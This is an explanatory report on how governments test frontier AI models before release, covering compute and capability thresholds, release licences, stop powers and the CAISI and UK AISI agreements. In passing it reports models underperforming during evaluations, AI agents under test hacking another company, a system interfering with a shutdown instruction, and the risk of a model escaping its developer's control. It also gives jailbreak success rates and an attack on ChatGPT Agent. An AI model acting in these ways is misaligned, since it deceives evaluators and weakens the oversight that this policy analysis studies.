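# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and legal licences to release them

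## What is tested, what is released, and five ways a government can act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Governments want to learn what such a model can do through pre-release evaluation, which means testing its capabilities or safeguards before people outside the developer can use it. Some legislators also want the power to refuse a release. A release licence, an official permission without which release is unlawful, would provide that power. As of December 2026, the US federal government tests models by agreement with their developers and has no general licensing requirement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. The bills in Congress on evaluation,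 audits and suspension have yet to become law, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, though some states already require developers to publish safety information.

### The model and its weights

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The numbers that set the strength of each connection are the model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, and the training process adjusts the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding desired outputs and penalising others. In integration, the developer builds the model into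 a system by adding filters, an interface and tools. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

The weights are data that anyone can copy, and whoever has a copy can run and alter the model. A filter in the finished system may block an answer that the model alone would give, so a government can learn little from a test report unless it knows whether the testers tested the model or the whole system.

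### From the developer's servers to everyone's

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four steps in a release matter most to a government, because the developer can take back less at each successive step.

Developers first use a new model internally, and leading companies have in-house systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. At this point the developer can still retrain the model, restrict it or delete it, but it would lose control of any stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The developer also cannot undo what a model has already done. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked another technology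 company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the incident helped prompt several of the bills now in Congress.

Next, the developer may give selected partners access, such as auditors, security firms or expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes this as staged release, in which experts examine how people use the model at one stage and the developer adds fixes before widening access. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company judged its model Mythos too dangerous for the public and gave it to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies. The developer can end a partner's access at any time, but the partner keeps what it has learned,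 including any software flaws it found with the model.

Hosted access lets the public query the model, through an app or through code, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the reasoning behind this to Shevlane's idea of "structured access", under which the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke access. A fix or a withdrawal reaches every user at once. In June 2026 Anthropic opened Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added guardrails, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals out and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version, and could act on the order only because the weights had never left its servers. Hosting still allows some leakage, because other developers can train their own models on a hosted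 model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can later remove the file, which hinders casual users, but they cannot delete copies people have already made. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

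A rule about "release" therefore has to specify which step it covers. Under the US executive order of June 2026, for example, developers can voluntarily give the government a period of access to a model before the trusted partners get it, well ahead of any public launch.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

"Is the model safe?" is too vague a question to test. A tester can measure what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold, but can only estimate how much harm would follow in the world.

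A capability test tries to measure a model's best performance, and testers call the effort to draw it out elicitation. Safeguards interfere with this, so developers often remove them first. The US government's testing centre, part of the standards agency NIST, announced in May 2026, when it was called CAISI, that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it, or that the model performed below its ability during the test, a behaviour experimenters have observed.

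Testers evaluate safeguards by leaving them on and attacking them. The failure rate they measure depends heavily on how many times the attacker tries. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed (a simplification), the same safeguards would fail against a single attempt only about 7% of the time.

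Risk also depends on facts that neither kind of test provides: who would have access, what else they would need to do harm, and what they could already do without this model. The last is the idea behind marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. They describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

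The risk from a model with a dangerous capability and strong safeguards depends largely on how it is released. If the developer offers only hosted access, the safeguards may keep the risk low. If the developer publishes the weights, users can fine-tune the safeguards away, and the risk then depends on the capability. OpenAI took account of this when it released its gpt-oss models with open weights in 2025. It trained versions for misuse itself and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. In the same year, several companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards and judged for themselves whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

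### The five instruments

A government's options differ in who must act, who sees the test results, what happens if the results are bad, and who must prove what.

| Instrument | Who must act | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation | Nobody; the developer may offer the model and the government may test it | The government tester and the developer; the public only if one of them publishes | Nothing by law; the developer may fix the model, delay it or release it anyway | Nobody has to prove anything |
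| Disclosure duty | The developer, who must publish or file stated information | The regulator, and the public where the law requires publication | The developer must report it and may still release | The state must prove that the developer withheld or falsified information |
| Independent replication | A second tester, with access and test details from the developer | Whoever commissioned the work; others if they publish | The original claim loses support; release is unaffected | The second tester must show that its own result is sound |
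| Capability threshold | Whoever the rule names as tester, then whoever bears the duty | Whoever applies the threshold | The stated duty or restriction begins | Depends on the wording: someone must show that the model reaches the level, or the developer must show that it does not |
| Release licence | The developer must apply and an agency must decide | The agency and the developer | Release remains unlawful | The developer must prove that the model meets the standard |

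Evaluation, disclosure and replication produce information. A threshold defines when that information triggers action, and a licence determines who can refuse a release. Much of the public argument about "mandatory testing" confuses these measures, even though a government can require a test without giving anyone the power to act on the result.

Suppose a developer has a finished model on Monday morning and has promised customers hosted access on Thursday. It has found in one of its own tests that, with the safeguards off, the model gives real help to someone attacking a water plant's control software.

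Under voluntary evaluation, the developer has no obligation to the government that day. It may give CAISI a version of the model without safeguards, as other developers have done. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The developer could also make a similar arrangement with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as Microsoft has, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. If the government's testers find something worse, the developer can still open access on Thursday. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the public may not hear about the finding.

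Under a disclosure duty, the developer would spend Monday writing a report. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before deploying it (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Once the developer has published an accurate report, it can launch on Thursday despite the water-plant result. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements, but not for having built a dangerous model.

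Independent replication requires the developer to give a second party access to the model and enough detail to repeat the test: the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring. An auditor instead checks whether the developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard, possibly without rerunning any tests. An auditor might therefore find that the developer followed its own safety plan perfectly even though the water-plant test was badly designed. Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

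Under a capability threshold, the developer compares its test result with a line set beforehand. If the line is "meaningful help with an attack on critical infrastructure", the model has probably crossed it, which triggers whatever the rule requires, such as a duty to notify, tighter security for the weights, or perhaps a bar on release. A threshold has no effect unless the rule attaches a consequence to it. The June order oddly combines a classified threshold with a voluntary framework. Its line rests on a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. A developer without access to the benchmark therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The wording of a threshold also matters,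 because a rule that applies only when testers *show* a dangerous ability would have missed the 2025 models whose makers merely could not rule one out, while a rule that applies *unless* the developer rules it out would have covered them.

Under a release licence, the developer files an application on Monday and cancels Thursday's release. It now has to persuade the agency that its safeguards are good enough despite the awkward result, and doubt counts against the developer. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared an idea of this kind to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new products.

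### Licence and stop power

A stop power is legal authority to suspend a model when danger is shown, where the developer needed no prior permission to release it. If the government does nothing, the release goes ahead, whereas under a licence it does not. Describing a stop power as a lighter licence, as people often do, misses this difference.

Under a stop power, the developer can still release its model on Thursday unless an official learns of the water-plant result, gathers evidence and acts in time. How hard it is to stop a release depends on how the law is written. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Frontier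 Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Both bills require the government to justify stepping in, so an understaffed agency puts the public at risk, whereas under a licence it delays developers. A stop power also does little once a developer has published the model's weights.

Some proposals mix the two. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA a model for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. To deploy the model, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the government never responded, the developer would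 therefore have to wait at most 60 days before releasing the model.

An instrument's legal form does not settle how it works in practice. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Mondaq describes the threat of immediate export controls behind it. If the Monday developer expects a refusal to bring an order like the one Anthropic received over Fable 5, its call to CAISSI is only formally voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong that pressure is. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

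## Deciding which models are covered and who sets the threshold

A government that requires testing or licences must also decide which models to cover. Legislators and officials have used four kinds of criteria: the computation used to train a model, the size or spending of the company behind it, the abilities it shows in tests, and the harm it could foreseeably cause. A developer can check the first two before training, but they are only loosely related to danger. Tested abilities and foreseeable harm track danger more closely, but they depend on evidence that arrives late. Most actual rules therefore combine several criteria.

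### Training compute

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps. The total grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training data, so it can stand in for both. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives that figure in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's transparency law as enacted, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run.

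Developers have to plan and reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so they can estimate the total computation before they start. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to do so, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They have to give the figure to two significant digits (for example, 2.3×10^25) and explain how they calculated it. SB 53 also applies from the start of training if the developer intends to use enough computation to cross its threshold. None of the other thresholds gives a government this much warning about a particular model.

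In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be covered. The developer can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it treats them as a way of managing the risk. Since the most advanced models keep improving, a developer could in principle win an exemption because its rivals had pulled ahead, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

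A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing capacity grows, more developers exceed it, including many who are well behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated the total computation that would be available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes using trends from 2017 to 2023. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence, though it notes that its method probably undercounts. Meanwhile, better data and algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the developers behind the frontier, but it could also miss more dangerous models.

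Heim and Koessler discussed these limits in 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises their scheme, which placed the frontier at 10^25 FLOP and treated 10^26 as beyond it. A threshold at the frontier might already include models with dangerous abilities, while one at 10^24 would be more cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily. The 2025 paper recommends using compute mainly as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination.

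The EU's legislators expected to revise the AI Act's compute threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes it as an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology and be supplemented by capability benchmarks, and the Commission can amend it without a new statute. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The EU's experience so far suggests that letting an executive body amend the threshold makes quick revision possible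 but does not guarantee it.

### Company size and cost

SB 53 adds a second test, based on revenue. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and carries most of the law's duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties and do not face the law's civil penalties. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the law's findings that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then have to legislate again.

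The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, also sets its thresholds in dollars. The computing power used to develop a system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous year. A rich conglomerate with a new and unprofitable AI division would therefore meet California's revenue test but not this one.

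The cost test's threshold in operations changes with the price of computing, though perhaps not as its drafters would want. If a dollar of rented computing buys 10^18 operations (an assumed round figure), $100 million buys 10^26, which is California's threshold. If prices halve, the bill's threshold rises to 2×10^26 without any decision by Congress or the department, and some models that were above it are no longer covered. The bill does not specify whether "developed" covers failed runs and experiments as well as the final training run, which could change the cost considerably. The department could settle such points when it updates the definitions, as it would have to do every year.

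A company can look up last year's revenue before it trains anything, and an outsider can often check it. But a start-up that launches in January and grows quickly stays outside both revenue tests until the following January, however capable its model is. Over a longer period, the tests cover too many companies instead, because growth and inflation push more of them over a fixed dollar amount. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford to comply, which may be a good reason to use it, but it does not measure what a model can do.

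The Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the act would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

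### Measured capability

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to qualify as Critical is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. That September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

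Anthropic has two levels for a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. Outsiders can follow that reasoning but can't check it against a number, because someone has to judge how much help is "significant" and which weapons are "novel".

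Before training, a developer can only forecast which capability level a model will reach. When a developer contests its model's classification, the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results, based for instance on how earlier models improved with scale. A firm answer requires testing, and it can still change after release if someone fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools. Capability thresholds have a clear advantage over compute figures because a dangerous model still meets them if it is trained more efficiently. But they stop distinguishing among leading models once all of them reach the top level. OpenAI's first model rated Critical, the top level in its framework, came only about seven months after its first model rated High.

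The US government's own capability threshold is the classified one in the June order, Executive Order 14409. Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop the benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consulting other officials, but is loosely worded. The phrase most directly refers to choosing the threshold. The usual interpretation, shared by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is that it also gives the director the final decision on individual models. The firm points out that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

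The order has no compute or revenue test, so a small company's model could qualify on paper, but officials may not look for it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) places cheap open-weight models below the threshold for now, and quotes a start-up founder who thinks small models cannot yet do cybersecurity work independently. The NSA says it wants wider access, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive has said that the company submitted Astra for review, according to CBS News, so the public knows how OpenAI classified the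 model but not whether the government designated it.

### Foreseeable harm

The fourth kind of line sets a level of damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill, with its line of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, counts only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" with the same two amounts. The Kill Switch Act uses much lower ones, ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the harm must already have happened. (Its emergency power also covers other incidents, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down.)

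SB 53 contains a version of marginal risk. It doesn't count the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same help, but not by showing that a competitor's model does.

To apply a harm threshold before any harm occurs, someone has to estimate the risk a model poses in the world. Capability tests supply only part of the evidence, and little of it is available before training. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that thresholds of this kind are better justified than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on them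 when making decisions. That still seems right, since $1 billion in damage remains serious however chips and algorithms change, while the abilities that could cause it will change. Baker Botts knew of no disclosed AI incident that had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so officials have little experience of estimating when one is near.

### Three developers

Imagine three developers that offer hosted access in both the United States and the EU.

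A large laboratory has trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and earned $20 billion from AI last year. Its model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A start-up has used 2×10^26 FLOP, with investors' money. It earned $40 million last year and spent $600 million on research. Its model is mediocre at cyberattacks but gives serious help with biological weapons when the safeguards are off.

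A company that earned $5 million last year has downloaded an open-weight model that another company trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, and has fine-tuned it with only 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuned model is as good at cyberattacks as the laboratory's.

| Test | Laboratory | Start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Probably missed |
| SB 53: 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed |
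| SB 53: $500 million revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Kill Switch Act: $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue | Covered | Missed on revenue | Missed on both |
| NSA's classified cyber threshold | Probably reaches it | Probably missed | Probably reaches it, if anyone tests the model |
| Anthropic's draft: $1 billion or 50 people, for the largest developers only | Within scope | Missed on size | Missed on size |

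Every test covers the laboratory. The start-up crosses both compute lines but escapes California's heavier duties because it earns so little, and a threshold that measures only cyber ability would miss its model's help with biological weapons. It would also escape Anthropic's draft if the bill keeps the size test from the company's June framework. Baker Botts describes that test as covering developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The separate threshold of $1 billion or 50 people would then matter only for companies that had already met one of those financial conditions.

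The adapter is the hardest case. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, and the adapter used less than a hundredth of that. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure almost as a fixed rule, but the guidelines treat it only as an indication of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A jump to frontier-level cyber ability looks like a significant change, so the Commission could try to treat the adapter as a provider, though it would first have to learn about the model.

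California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the adapter even if the original model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself used or intends to use. The original company would still have duties for the model it trained, but it may not know what the adapter did with it. Only the NSA's test measures the ability that makes the adapter's model dangerous, and under a voluntary system the adapter has no duty to submit the model.

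### Who should draw the line

How much harm is too much is a political judgement. No test can show whether the limit should be 10 deaths or 50, and an elected legislature has the best claim to decide. But a legislature is badly placed to keep a compute figure or a list of dangerous abilities current. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The law does give the department sensible criteria for a threshold. Developers should be able to tell early whether they are covered, the check should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple to check and lets developers know early whether they are covered. That is hard to know early with a capability threshold, and the answer is hard for others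 to verify as long as only the developer has access to the model.

Developers know their own models best and can revise a threshold within days. SB 53 relies on this. It requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use but does not prescribe any. But a developer whose model crosses its own threshold may lose sales or have to delay a release, so it has a reason to define the threshold loosely. OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical is some evidence that companies will apply a threshold against their commercial interest, but a regulator cannot infer from it whether a competitor with a looser definition would have made the same decision.

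A security agency has less commercial interest in which models are covered and knows more about real attacks. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what adversaries can do and which systems are weak. But according to a Semafor article, the real value of early access is the head start it gives the government, possibly for offensive cyber operations as well as defence. An agency that benefits from seeing models early has a reason to cover more of them. Ropes & Gray also expects foreign developers to hesitate before handing models to a US intelligence service, and the NSA's expertise is poorly suited to assessing the start-up's biological risk.

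The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is faulty, no outsider has the access and expertise to catch the error. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in the field, and they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

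This would help with errors more than with conflicts of interest. The centres are independent of the developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might readily report a badly designed test but hesitate to say that its sponsor had set the scope too broadly. A second reporting line, to Congress for example, would address this conflict better than a different contractor would.

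There are serious reasons to keep the test secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary with the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to do well or badly on them. But Hickok objects that outsiders cannot find out where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

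The reasons for secrecy apply much more to the test tasks than to the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, for which the government has published technical limits for decades, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests a public computing or capability screen for AI, so that developers can tell whether they face a review. The analogy is imperfect because key length is measured in bits and cyber ability has no comparable unit. A published threshold would have to be a verbal description, like OpenAI's, or a rough proxy like compute. Even a verbal description would let a developer adapting an existing model see that its model might qualify, which it cannot learn from the present order.

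A civilian technical agency seems best placed to write and update that public line. The standards agency NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, can publish drafts, take comments and cover biology as well as cyber. Under the order, others set the threshold and only consult NIST's director. A standards body would bring in more outside expertise, but it usually moves slowly and often relies on staff from the companies concerned. The NSA could still run the classified tests, and the legislature could set the level of harm the line is meant to prevent. Whoever sets the line would also need the power to designate a model on evidence of its abilities, regardless of how much its developer earned or spent on training. Otherwise the adapter would remain outside the rules.

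## Testing a model with the government before release

In the United States and Britain, government testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Even a developer whose model crosses the NSA's classified threshold can decline to submit it. The largest American developers have mostly cooperated, under agreements that go back to 2024.

### The agreements

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before deployment. That April it agreed to test models jointly with its new American counterpart, then also called the AI Safety Institute. The US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The two institutes published results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

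The second Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI. CAISI renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and announced agreements with three more developers in May 2026. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, but CAISI continued testing.

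### How a test proceeds

CAISI's agreements allow it to test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the developer. The developer first gives the testers access, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The testers don't need the weights for this, because the developer can keep the model on its own servers and turn off the filters for them alone. The developer could then, in principle, see what they ask. CAISI says its agreements also support testing in classified environments, where the government would presumably want to hide its questions from the developer. Testers who held the weights could also fine-tune the model themselves, as any user could after an open-weight release.

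CAISI's May announcement mentions no minimum period for a test, and the time needed varies a great deal. UK AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours per successful run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A dozen runs of that length would take three weeks one after another, though testers can run several at once. UK AISI spent five months building the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Testers therefore probably need to start designing a test before the model arrives.

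The testers choose which tests to run. Both institutes have concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and they also try to get past the models' safeguards. Some tests are sets of questions. CAISSI, as CAISI has been called since the autumn, worked with the company Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Other tests give the model tools and a goal and let it work for hours. The testers then read the record of what it did.

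The developer receives the test results before the public, which may never see them. In the United States, staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. In Britain, the AI Security Institute shares its findings with the companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that the Prime Minister saw the institute's results on GPT-6.2 Astra before they became public in December 2026. By then, OpenAI had been selling the model for two weeks.

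These arrangements don't oblige the developer to act on a bad result, but developers often do, because many findings are faults they would want to fix anyway. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two unknown security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It later combined them with an attack on the AI itself and succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI apparently found this only after release, which suggests that a short test beforehand can miss serious problems even when the testers are good and the developer is helpful.

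Safeguards have improved while the institutes have been testing them. UK AISI's attackers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules). For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers also worked on safeguards themselves over this period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from government testing.

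### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". A draft in May had allowed 90 days.

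The 30 days are a maximum, and the period ends when the partners receive the model. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected security firms on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government could get it as early as August 2. If officials found a serious problem on August 30, the developer could postpone both dates, release the model only to the partners, or change nothing. The wording is unclear about when the 30 days would start if the developer had planned to skip the partner stage.

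The framework also lets the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated reasons are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It also calls for a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and for helping operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The access period therefore serves partly as a head start for defenders. That is a sensible use of it, but a head start succeeds only if defenders can fix the flaws in time, whereas a test only has to show what the model can do. Officials can learn in a week that a model finds flaws in hospital software, but the hospitals may need months to fix them.

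Joint selection gives the government some influence over who can use a powerful model first. The White House order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for firms that officials leave out. It does require protections for the developer's secrets, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its agreement or another law.

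Section 3(c) says that nothing in Section 3 allows the government to make developers get a licence, clearance or permit before they build a new model or make it available to others. But the order expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used such a power to impose export controls on Anthropic's models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies had completed the framework by its deadline and were discussing next steps. The framework's tests cover only cyberattacks, so pre-release testing for biological or chemical dangers still depends on CAISSI's separate agreements. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had announced the day before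 that the framework was final, but had not published the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. The reasons for keeping the test tasks secret hardly apply to a timetable, or to a rule for reviews that overrun.

### What the tests have found

The most informative public results come from UK AISI's simulated company networks, which testers call cyber ranges. The model gets a goal and works without human help. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the target as a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version saved later in development finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but even one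 success showed that the model could carry out the whole attack.

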